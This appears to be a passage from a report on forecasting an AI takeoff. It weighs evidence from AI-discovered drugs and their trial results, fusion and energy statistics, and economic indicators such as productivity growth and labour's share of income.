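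For any one disease, a higher success rate could also bring the first effective treatment sooner. Suppose developers try one drug at a time, and each attempt takes four years to get through phase 2. With a one in three chance of success, they need three attempts on average, or 12 years. Doubling the chance to two in three cuts the average to one and a half attempts, or six years. Developers who can afford to test several drugs at once don't have to wait that long, which is why Amodei strongly emphasises parallel work.

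### What "AI-discovered" covers

AI can help choose a drug's target, design the molecule, or predict how it will behave in the body. AIAIAI.FYI points out that developers may use AI for one of these steps or all of them, and that there is no agreed standard for how much AI use makes a drug "AI-discovered".

The number of AI drugs in clinical trials depends heavily on the definition. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites an analysis, presented at a meeting of US cancer doctors, that found 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials. It also cites a count of 6,147 drugs in clinical development, of which only 67, or about 1%, were AI-discovered molecules and only 24 had a target that AI had discovered.

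FDA records don't classify drugs by whether AI helped discover them, so no official body can settle whether an AI-discovered drug has been approved. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reported in July that none had won FDA approval. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reported the same in October, and AIAIAI.FYI listed none when it last checked in mid-November.

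### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best test of what AI can do from the start of drug discovery. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. One of the company's AI systems ranked possible targets and picked out TNIK, a protein few researchers had considered for this disease. Another designed the molecule. The company took about 18 months to go from target to preclinical candidate, and then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

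In the phase 2a trial, Insilico's researchers randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in every group. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took the highest single dose, 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those who took the placebo.

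This is encouraging but weak evidence that the drug works. Each group had only about 18 patients. AJMC, a medical news site, gives the 95% confidence interval for the change in the placebo group as −116.1 to +75.6 millilitres. If the result for the 60-milligram group was about as uncertain, the interval for the difference between the groups runs from roughly −17 to +254 millilitres, which includes no benefit. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive. But the company reports that larger doses had larger effects, which is less likely to happen by chance than one good result among three doses.

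The phase 3 trial should settle the question. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, describes a plan to give 320 patients at 47 centres in China either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks and compare how fast their lung capacity declines. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose. Since each patient is treated for 52 weeks, the trial can't end before September 2027, and if recruitment takes a year, it can't end before autumn 2028. The phase 2a researchers wanted larger trials with patients from around the world, but this trial is only in China.

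Much of the time was spent between trials. About 15 months passed between the publication of the phase 2a results in June 2025 and the first phase 3 dose, nearly as long as it took to get from target to candidate.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, will probably be the first arguably AI-discovered drug to receive an FDA decision. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. The biotech company Nimbus discovered the drug, and the Japanese drug company Takeda is seeking approval.

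Takeda compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). That is about one more patient with clear skin for every four or five given zasocitinib instead of deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, who led the trial, thinks zasocitinib did better because it acts more selectively on TYK2 and suppresses an inflammatory signal for longer.

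pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA has begun a priority review and will decide in mid-March 2027. The drug's phase 3 results cover nearly 3,000 patients, so the evidence that it works is far stronger than for rentosertib.

The evidence about AI is weaker. AIAIAI.FYI describes the "AI-discovered" label as disputed, because Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Other scientists had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis. The trial supports the idea that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, but it doesn't test whether AI can find what causes a disease.

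If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, the approval should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a takeoff is under way, though many news outlets will probably announce the first AI-discovered drug. The drug's discovery and main trials were complete by autumn 2026, so approval is about equally likely with or without a takeoff.

### Isomorphic Labs and other companies

Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs to design drugs with AI, and he runs both it and Google DeepMind. The company raised $5 billion in November 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Hassabis said that its AI was designing molecules with "unprecedented precision and speed" and that the money would help move its first drugs "towards clinical trials". The company also reported good preclinical results for drugs against cancer and immune diseases. Its AI may well be among the best in the industry, but outsiders can't tell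 whether better molecules will lead to better treatments until people take the drugs.

Other companies have had failures. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, but the drug did not get past an early trial. One failure is weak evidence against AI, since most drugs fail anyway. But the famous successes are a selected group, so a fair comparison needs to include every drug that entered trials.

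| Drug or company | What AI did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 began in September |
| Zasocitinib | Helped design a molecule for a known target | FDA decision due in mid-March 2027 |
| Isomorphic Labs | Designs molecules | No trials yet |
| Verge's ALS drug | Identified the drug | Failed in an early trial |

### Success rates by phase

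Several analyses have compared AI-discovered drugs with the industry average. Jayanth's *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* introduces the first, which came out in 2024 and found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, roughly the same as for other drugs.

The phase 1 advantage depends on the baseline. The FDA's figure for all drugs is 70%, while IntuitionLabs cites historical averages of 40 to 65%. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, so a high success rate suggests AI is good at designing molecules that people can tolerate. Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether the developers chose the right target.

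More recent data support much the same conclusion. IQVIA (2026), a company that analyses health data, checked which drug programmes had really used AI and found that they succeeded in phase 2 about as often as the others. Too few had completed phase 3 for a useful comparison. IQVIA found better results among small and new drug companies, but the industry's overall success rate had not changed since the previous year.

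The samples are still very small. Of the 117 AI-enabled drugs in the analysis from the cancer meeting, 60 had completed phase 1 but only eight had completed a later stage. If eight drugs enter phase 2, a 33% success rate would produce between two and three successes on average, and a 50% rate four. Chance can easily cause a difference of that size, so AI could already have raised the phase 2 success rate by half without anyone being able to tell.

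These results are also several years behind the technology. A drug that finishes phase 2 in 2026 started with the AI of the early 2020s, before companies had agents that could plan and run research for days. The phase 2 figures are therefore good evidence that older AI tools did not solve the problem of choosing targets, but they are poor evidence about what the AI of late 2026 can do and almost no evidence about Amodei's virtual biologists.

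### LEAP's forecast for drug sales

LEAP asked its panel what share of sales of recently approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered ones. The experts forecast 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters predicted 45% for 2040.

The experts could give low numbers for 2027 and 2030 without doubting AI's abilities, because almost every drug that regulators will approve by 2030 is already in human trials, and on the stricter count only about 1% of drugs in trials are AI-discovered. The 2040 forecast is mostly about drugs that will enter trials by the early 2030s, so AI that doesn't exist yet could help discover some of them.

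Sales add a further delay. Deucravacitinib's maker expected it to sell more than $1 billion a year, but three years after its 2022 launch, annual sales were only $291 million. A single popular drug can also distort the measure. Some analysts think zasocitinib could eventually sell $5 billion a year if regulators approve it for more diseases. The experts' 5% forecast for 2030 could then look too high or too low depending on whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered.

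Forecasting the share of *new trials* that involve AI-chosen targets would be more useful for detecting a takeoff, because the results would arrive years earlier and one best-selling drug could not dominate them.

### Early and late signs in medicine

The dates in the table below assume that AI becomes able to do all of a biologist's desk work in January 2028, and that a drug still needs six years of trials and one year of review. The trials take one year for phase 1, two for phase 2 and three for phase 3, including the gaps between phases.

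| Sign | When it could first appear | Position in late 2026 | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time and fewer molecules to reach a candidate | 2028 | 12 to 18 months and 60 to 200 molecules on average at Insilico | Companies choosing easier targets |
| More drugs entering trials | 2029 | 117 AI-enabled drugs so far, on the broader count | An investment boom |
| Higher phase 2 success | 2032 | About the same as for other drugs | Companies avoiding difficult diseases |
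| Higher phase 3 success | 2035 | Too few results | Better choice of patients, or easier comparisons |
| More approvals | 2036 | No AI-discovered drug approved | Looser rules, or an emergency such as COVID |
| Lower death rates | Late 2030s or after | US cancer death rates falling about 2% a year | Less smoking, earlier detection, or wider use of existing drugs |

An even earlier sign would be a sudden rise in major new laboratory tools, since Amodei expects ten or more a year instead of one. But scientists often recognise a tool's importance only much later, as they did with CRISPR, so it would be hard to write a resolution criterion for this sign.

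The time taken to reach a drug candidate is the quickest sign to measure, but it is weak evidence. Insilico uses its own figures to compare its projects with an industry range, and it chooses which projects to start. An independent test would give several companies the same new targets and measure how long each took to produce a molecule that passed the same animal tests.

The number of drugs entering trials is harder to manipulate because developers register trials publicly. A survey reported by Axios suggested that new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years, a modest increase that money alone could produce. A tripling within two years would be much harder to explain without AI, although some companies might just be testing worse drugs.

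The Phase 2 success rate is probably the best single sign of better medicine, because Phase 2 trials test drugs in patients and produce results about four years before approvals. Researchers should measure it separately for targets that no earlier drug had shown to work. Otherwise companies could raise the average by making drugs like zasocitinib, which improve on existing ones. A rise from 33% to 60% across a hundred drugs with new targets would be strong evidence that AI understands disease better than people did.

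Death rates matter most to patients, but they are the last measure to show progress. Amodei thinks AI could cut cancer deaths by 95% or more. At the recent decline of 2% a year, a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. Achieving it in ten years would require a decline of about 26% a year. A decline that fast would be easy to distinguish from the old trend, but a takeoff that began in 2028 might be over long before it appeared in the statistics.

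### Why better diagnosis is a different kind of sign

AI has improved much faster at diagnosing illness than at curing it. *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study Microsoft AI published in October 2026, in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, and doctors who could use reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%.

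This is strong evidence that AI can reason about medicine at least as well as skilled people. The system had to decide what to find out next, which is closer to a doctor's work than answering exam questions. But each simulated case already had a correct diagnosis, so the researchers could mark the AI's answer straight away.

A prediction about an untested drug can't be checked against a known answer. A researcher may have an excellent argument for blocking the protein TNIK in scarred lungs, but still has to give patients a drug that does this for a year and measure their breathing. An AI twice as good at diagnosis would recognise lung fibrosis more often, but patients would still depend on existing treatments.

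Better diagnosis could speed up discovery a little by helping trials find suitable patients sooner and leave out people who have a different disease. It could also save lives directly where good treatments exist. But how quickly hospitals adopt it depends on much more than its accuracy.

Earlier diagnosis can make medicine look more successful than it is. Suppose a patient will die of an incurable disease in 2032, and an AI diagnoses it in 2027, two years before a doctor would have. The patient's survival after diagnosis rises from three years to five, although the date of death is the same. Anyone who uses medical statistics to look for a takeoff should therefore count deaths in the whole population, because survival after diagnosis can rise even when no treatment has improved.

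## Judging advances in energy

Three possible signs of a takeoff appear in energy news: AI using more electricity, inventions such as fusion, and growth in the world's total energy production. They differ greatly as evidence, though people often treat them as one. AI's electricity use can rise sharply without a takeoff. Inventions take years to get from the laboratory to the grid. A sudden jump in total production would be very strong evidence, but it would probably come only after robots had taken over much of the world's physical work.

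### How much electricity AI uses

Electricity meters don't separate AI from other computing, so researchers have to estimate AI's share. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, multiplies the number of servers in US data centres by the power each draws, then adds cooling and other equipment. It estimates that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, which was 4.7% of US electricity.

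Other estimates are much higher. Smith and colleagues' growth rate of 22% implies about 234 TWh for 2025, while Canary Media cites a report that puts the figure at nearly 313 TWh. That gap of a third is larger than a year's growth, so anyone who switches sources between years could mistake it for a surge.

LEAP asked its panel in August and September 2025 what share of US electricity would go to training and running AI:

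| Group | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Median superforecaster | 3% | 6% | 10% |

A quarter of the experts expected AI's share to exceed 20% by 2040, close to the share used by all of US industry. Some experts with high forecasts thought superintelligence would probably exist by then. Other experts expected efficiency gains, a collapse in investment, or a move of data centres abroad to hold the share down. The median forecast implies that AI's share grows by about 21% a year from 2027 to 2030 but by less than 6% a year in the following decade.

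The panel's forecast for 2030 still looks reasonable. Smith and colleagues expect data centres to use 11.8% of US electricity that year, with a range from 9.5 to 15.3%. They expect AI servers to account for 55% of data centre use, which is 6.5% of US electricity, or about 7.4% with cooling. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives a range of 9 to 17% for all data centres.

Worldwide, the share is smaller. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In which year will AI infrastructure account for 10% or more* gave a 14% chance that AI alone would reach 10% of world electricity before 2031. Reaching 10% would take more than three times the electricity that the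 IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030, so 14% seems too high.

### Why rising use is weak evidence

Companies build data centres because they expect customers, and investors fund them because they expect profits, but both can be wrong. The largest technology companies can no longer pay for all the construction themselves, so the IEA expects growth in electricity use to depend on investor sentiment. An investment boom would therefore raise AI's electricity use even if AI were not speeding up its own development.

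The sign could also be missing during a real takeoff. In a software-only takeoff the stock of chips stays fixed, so AI could improve greatly while drawing about as much power as before. Research is also a small part of the total. Smith and colleagues assume that training accounted for about 35% of the power that AI servers drew in 2024 and will account for 20% in 2030. The rest goes to running models, mostly for users. If an AI company doubled the electricity it used for research, the national figures would hardly change.

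Efficiency gains make the figures even harder to interpret. According to the IEA, the energy needed for an AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If people had kept requesting the same kinds of task, those data centres would have completed at least 15 times as many as the year before. But people have moved to video, long reasoning and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. The same 50% rise could therefore reflect a large number of short questions or a much smaller number of long research projects.

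Idle servers also add to total electricity use. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers draw 20% of their maximum power when idle, but some industry experts think the figure could be 50%. In one of the report's scenarios, idle power and the utilisation rate of servers that run models are both ten percentage points higher than expected, which raises electricity use in 2030 by more than 20% with the same number of chips.

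If AI's share reaches 7% in 2030, a forecaster should therefore barely change their probability of a takeoff. A far larger share would be somewhat informative, because somebody must find the AI valuable enough to pay for the power.

### What a fusion plant has to achieve

Fusion is the energy invention that people most often propose as a sign of superintelligence. It releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen. The fuel must become a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their atoms, and stay hot and dense long enough to react.

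Physicists measure the success of a fusion experiment with *Q*, the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy that heats the plasma. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, notes that only one machine has passed *Q* = 1, the National Ignition Facility in California, which heats its fuel with lasers. When it first did so in 2022, 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a *Q* of about 1.5. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, about a hundred times what the fusion released.

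A power plant therefore needs a much higher *Q*. Suppose its heating system turns half the electricity it draws into heat in the plasma, and its turbines turn 40% of all the heat into electricity. For each unit of heat it adds to the plasma, the plant draws 2 units of electricity and generates 0.4 × (*Q* + 1) units, so it breaks even at *Q* = 4. At *Q* = 10 it generates 4.4 units, which leaves 2.4 to run its magnets and pumps and to sell.

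Selling electricity at a competitive price is harder still. A fusion plant has to run reliably for years and pay back its construction cost, while its competitors get cheaper. In 2025, for the first time, solar power was the largest source of growth in the world's energy supply, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*.

### SPARC and Helion in late 2026

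Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company in Massachusetts, is building a *tokamak* called SPARC. A tokamak uses powerful magnets to hold plasma in a ring. The company designed SPARC to exceed *Q* = 10, which leaves a wide margin for reaching 1. Shankland, who works for the company, says operators could reach 1 either by running the magnets at their full strength of 12.2 tesla with the plasma in a relatively calm state, or by using weaker fields and a state that keeps the plasma's edge hotter and its pressure higher.

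The company said SPARC was about 75% complete in April and roughly 80% complete in July. At that pace it would be finished in summer 2027. This is at the late end of the chief executive's estimate of early to mid-2027, reported in Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion*. Operators will then start with gentle test runs and raise the power gradually, so reaching a *Q* above 1 will take longer.

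Unlike SPARC, ARC is designed to generate electricity. Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026) describes it as a 400-megawatt plant that the company wants to start running near Richmond, Virginia, in the early 2030s. If ARC ran 90% of the time, it would produce about 3.2 TWh a year. The world's electricity use grew by about 800 TWh in 2025, so covering that year's growth would take about 250 such plants.

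Helion, in Washington state, has a more aggressive schedule and a less conventional machine. It fires two rings of plasma into each other and aims to draw electricity directly from the changing magnetic field, without a steam turbine. *Kernfusion*, an article in the German science magazine *Spektrum*, calls the design controversial. In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028. It is already building the plant, Orion, but Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*, describes uncertainty about the 2028 date. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the company has begun to hedge about when it will sell electricity.

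### What AI has done for fusion

AI has already helped control plasma, which can become unstable within milliseconds. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an AI controller in a simulator, then let it run the 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak in Lausanne. It held plasma in several shapes and also held two separate plasmas at once. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used AI on a tokamak in San Diego to predict one type of instability about 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to adjust the machine and avoid it.

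These are real advances, but they used existing research machines and did not produce net energy. AI can also help engineers test designs in simulation, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems has promoted AI tools from Nvidia for this purpose. But experts' most common doubt about SPARC was about its magnets. Nobody had built superconducting magnets of that kind at the necessary size until the company tested a prototype in 2021. People solved that problem through years of research, manufacturing and tests.

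If SPARC passes *Q* = 1 in 2027 or 2028, the news should barely affect anyone's estimate of a takeoff, though many people will probably connect it with AI. The design and most of the machine existed before AI agents could do days of research, so success is about equally likely with or without a takeoff. A better sign would be a new fusion design, proposed by AI after 2027, that reached *Q* = 1 in much less time than SPARC took.

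### Batteries, solar cells and predicted materials

New materials look like a faster route, because a laboratory can make a small sample without building a power plant. LEAP's experts expect about 30% of materials-science papers to involve AI by 2030, up from around 3% in 2022. One panellist thought the field suited AI because much of it involves searching through combinations of a fixed set of elements. Another doubted that AI would benefit the field much without new ways to collect data.

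The number of materials AI proposes is a poor measure of progress. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystals and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, which is good evidence that some predictions were right. But a stable crystal may be impossible to make cheaply, and most of the predicted crystals have no known use.

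The same year, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The robots worked quickly, but the software was not good enough at identifying what they had made. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, with colleagues, re-examined the X-ray data and argued that the laboratory had not made any new material. In their view, many of the samples were known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than the software assumed.

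Narrower searches have gone further, producing materials that work in test devices. Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI to reduce 32 million candidate battery materials to 18. They then made one of these, a solid electrolyte in which sodium replaces up to 70% of the lithium, and built a working test battery with it. In solar power, a German-led team used AI to choose molecules for one layer of a perovskite cell, a cheap alternative to silicon. With only about 150 experiments, the team raised a test cell's efficiency by about two percentage points, to 26.2%.

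A battery maker still needs a material that survives thousands of charges, does not catch fire and costs less than the one it replaces. Solar panels have to last for decades outdoors, where perovskites tend to break down. Engineers can speed up ageing tests with heat and bright light, but they have to check that the results match ageing at normal speed.

These results all date from 2023 and 2024, so they are poor evidence of what AI can invent in late 2026, but better evidence of where the delays lie. A forecaster should count materials that an outside laboratory has made and identified, and then products on sale that use them, and ignore the number of predictions.

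### What waits on construction

Engineers have understood the physics of gas power plants for generations, yet a large plant still takes about four years to plan, finance and build. An average overhead transmission line takes more than ten years, and the most recent US nuclear expansion took nearly two decades, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential* (2026). Even if AI solved every scientific problem in fusion tomorrow, the first plants would still need sites, permits, parts, builders and a connection to the grid.

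AI companies have run into these delays themselves. Because grid connections are slow, developers of US data centres have planned their own gas plants on site. The IEA reports that satellite images show only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and turbines are in short supply. To supply a data centre reliably without the grid, a plant also needs 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses.

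Better AI could shorten some of this work by preparing permit applications, planning construction and finding ways to send more power through existing lines. It could not by itself settle a lawsuit from people who live beside a planned power line. Solar panels and batteries avoid some of the delay because factories mass-produce them and builders can install them quickly. If a takeoff raises energy production, the increase will therefore probably come from solar power years before it comes from fusion.

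### The industrial explosion

Construction could speed up if AI and robots did it. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which robots and factories build more robots, factories and power plants. It resembles the chip-production loop but covers the whole physical economy. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start after an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly, because physical work is more varied, data about it are scarcer, and a factory takes longer to build than an AI takes to train.

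Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. At first, AI directs human workers through phones, cameras and headsets. They guess that this would make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive, and that people leaving desk jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would increase physical output roughly tenfold, but only once. Next, robots replace the human workers and build more robots, so growth can continue. Finally, very small machines build things atom by atom, which might let production double in days or weeks.

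The estimate for the robot stage starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 added about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output consisted of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Human labour makes up roughly half the cost of building things, which would slow the doubling, but robots can work day and night. Better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would at first double in about a year.

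A second method gives a similar answer. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so one that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories lengthens the payback time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it to about one year.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also concludes from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. The two estimates are not independent, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their first method. Including power stations and mines would lengthen the estimated doubling time, because they need more capital than factories for each dollar of output. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and at one point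 put the initial doubling time at "a few years". The most recent doubling of the number of robots worldwide took six years.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on the history of other industries, that the robot population will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, each takes 0.79 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the number of robots grows more than sixteenfold in three years, compared with eightfold if it doubled once a year.

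### What total energy production would show

Such an economy would need far more energy, and energy totals are hard to fake. At 2% growth a year, output doubles in about 35 years. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that world electricity demand grew by about 3% that year, 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand.

| Yearly growth | Time to double | Where the rate comes from |
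|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 54 years | World energy demand in 2025 |
| 2% | 35 years | A round figure for steady growth |
| 3% | 23 years | World electricity demand in 2025 |
| 3.8% | 19 years | The IEA's electricity forecast for 2027 |
| 15% | 5 years | No modern precedent worldwide |
| 100% | 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate for robots |

The forecast for 2027 comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, which attributes the growth to industry, appliances, electric cars, air conditioning and data centres. Even when it grew fastest after the Second World War, world electricity output took most of a decade to double. A doubling within five years would be very hard to explain without automated industry.

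A single country can double its electricity output within a few years using human workers, as China roughly did between 2000 and 2006, so a resolution criterion should use the world total.

Energy use would be a late sign even of an industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. Reaching a hundred million would take ten doublings, and that many robots, each drawing 500 watts around the clock, would use about 440 TWh a year, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The factories and mines that supply the robots would use more, but total energy use would still look ordinary for years.

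They might also stay ordinary if AI transformed only office work. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by just 1 to 4% in 2035. The estimate, which leaves out robots that build robots, assumes that most of the gains would be in services, which use little energy.

### Materials, land and politics

Critics of the industrial explosion point out that copper, lithium and other materials could run short. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined more. The human body also shows that a capable machine can be made mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This reply is convincing for the long run. But past economies grew by a few per cent a year and had decades to adapt, while an economy that doubles every year would have only months to open new mines.

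Land is less of a problem at first. A solar farm in a sunny place averages about 10 watts per square metre, so doubling the world's electricity with solar power would take about 330,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Poland. After seven doublings, solar farms would cover more than a quarter of all land. Fusion needs less space, but it adds heat. If fusion raised world energy use a hundredfold, that heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

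Politics could stop the process much earlier, and communities already oppose data centres. People usually reply that rivalry would push governments to build, since a country that held back could fall behind economically and militarily. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* One willing country would be enough to start an industrial explosion, but it would still need imported materials and machines, which other countries could withhold.

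### Energy signs in order of strength

The ranking reflects how much each sign should raise the probability of a takeoff if it appeared.

| Rank | Sign | Delay | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | World electricity output grows by at least 15% a year for two years | Years after robots can do most factory and building work | A rebound from a worldwide slump |
| 2 | Factories that make robots and power equipment double their output every year with hardly any new workers | One to three years after capable robots exist | A boom in one product; solar panels and smartphones have doubled about every two years |
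| 3 | Large gas plants in several countries take one year to plan and build, instead of about four | One to three years after AI can direct construction | Emergency rules, or buyers who pay extra for speed |
| 4 | Several new batteries or solar panels a year use materials that AI proposed | Five years or more | Companies that call ordinary software AI |
| 5 | AI uses more than 15% of US electricity by 2030 | None; it can come before a takeoff | An investment boom, idle servers or a change in how researchers estimate use |
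| 6 | SPARC passes *Q* = 1, or Helion sells electricity | Years of construction and testing | Success from human research that began long before |

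## Judging economic growth, investment and market prices

If AI and robots could do most work, companies could expand by building more of them. The number of workers would no longer limit what an economy can produce, so output would grow much faster. A rising share of income would go to the owners of machines, because employees would do less of the work. Interest rates would probably rise too, since companies would compete to borrow for machines that quickly pay for themselves.

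The economic effects of AGI would appear at different times. Traders can move share and bond prices within seconds of an announcement, and companies report revenue and investment every quarter. Productivity rises only after businesses have changed how they work, and statisticians then spend months revising the figures. The faster signs are easier to misread because they depend heavily on what people expect AI to do.

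### Tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year and proposed tests for whether one is near.

Cheaper computing does not by itself make an economy grow quickly. In one of Nordhaus's examples, an economy produces only information, where productivity rises quickly, and handicrafts, where it rises slowly. If people spend a larger share of their income on information as it gets cheaper, growth in the whole economy approaches the fast rate. If they soon have all the information they want, most of their spending goes to handicrafts, and growth falls towards the slow rate. The same reasoning applies to production, where growth depends on how easily companies can use computers in place of people and materials.

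One test is therefore whether consumers are spending a growing share of their money on industries with fast productivity growth. The other six concern production. As a singularity approaches, productivity and wages should grow faster, capital goods should get cheaper more quickly, and the amount of capital should rise rapidly compared with output. Capital's share of income should rise towards 100%, and so should information technology's share of all capital.

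Only the last two of these were happening in the United States, both slowly. Capital's share of income had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when that share reaches 80%. At the recent pace, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information technology's share of capital would take more than a century to get that high. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, but called this conclusion tentative and suggested repeating the tests.

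Participants in an online discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, objected that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data. The extrapolations also assume that the trends stay straight, which would not hold in a takeoff. The tests are better at showing whether a transformation has begun than at forecasting when one will begin.

### What the latest figures show

Four of the tests are easy to bring up to date:

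| Test | Result in 2015 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster productivity growth | Failed | 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947 |
| Rising capital share | Passed, slowly | Labour's share of business output is 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947 |
| Rising share of information capital | Passed, slowly | Software and research make up a growing share of business assets |
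| Faster wage growth | Failed | Hourly pay rose 0.7% in a year after inflation |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the rebound from the pandemic in 2020. A single quarter is weak evidence, however. The bureau first estimated that quarter's growth at 3.6%, and productivity rose only 2.4% over the full year. In manufacturing it fell slightly.

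Economists disagree about whether AI contributed to the improvement in US productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, who studies the effects of information technology on productivity, estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?* quotes his argument that companies were producing more with much less additional labour. The think tank CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* counters that productivity also rises when companies cut hours, as they did in 2009. When computers raised productivity in the 1990s, rising output drove the gains from the first year.

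The newest data weaken that objection a little, because hours worked rose by 0.2% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 while output rose by 2.6%. But output growth of 2.6% is ordinary, and productivity did not grow faster than Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025. A good resolution criterion would require productivity growth above 5% for two years in a row without a fall in hours worked, which would exclude most rebounds from recessions.

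The falling labour share looks more dramatic. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of US income. The 49.6% is not comparable with the 52.7% in the table because it counts only employees' pay and benefits, as a share of all US income. The bureau measures a share of business output and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work.

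Capital now receives about 47% of business output, if everything that does not go to labour counts as capital's share. If that share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, close to Nordhaus's original date. Reaching 80% by 2036 would take a rise of more than three points a year. Capital's share was rising long before AI could do much office work, so the record low in labour's share is only weak evidence of automation. Large profits at companies that sell chips and computing power could push labour's share lower without any change in how other businesses work.

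The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 such indicators. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence overall. Growth in output and in both measures of productivity were among the neutral indicators.

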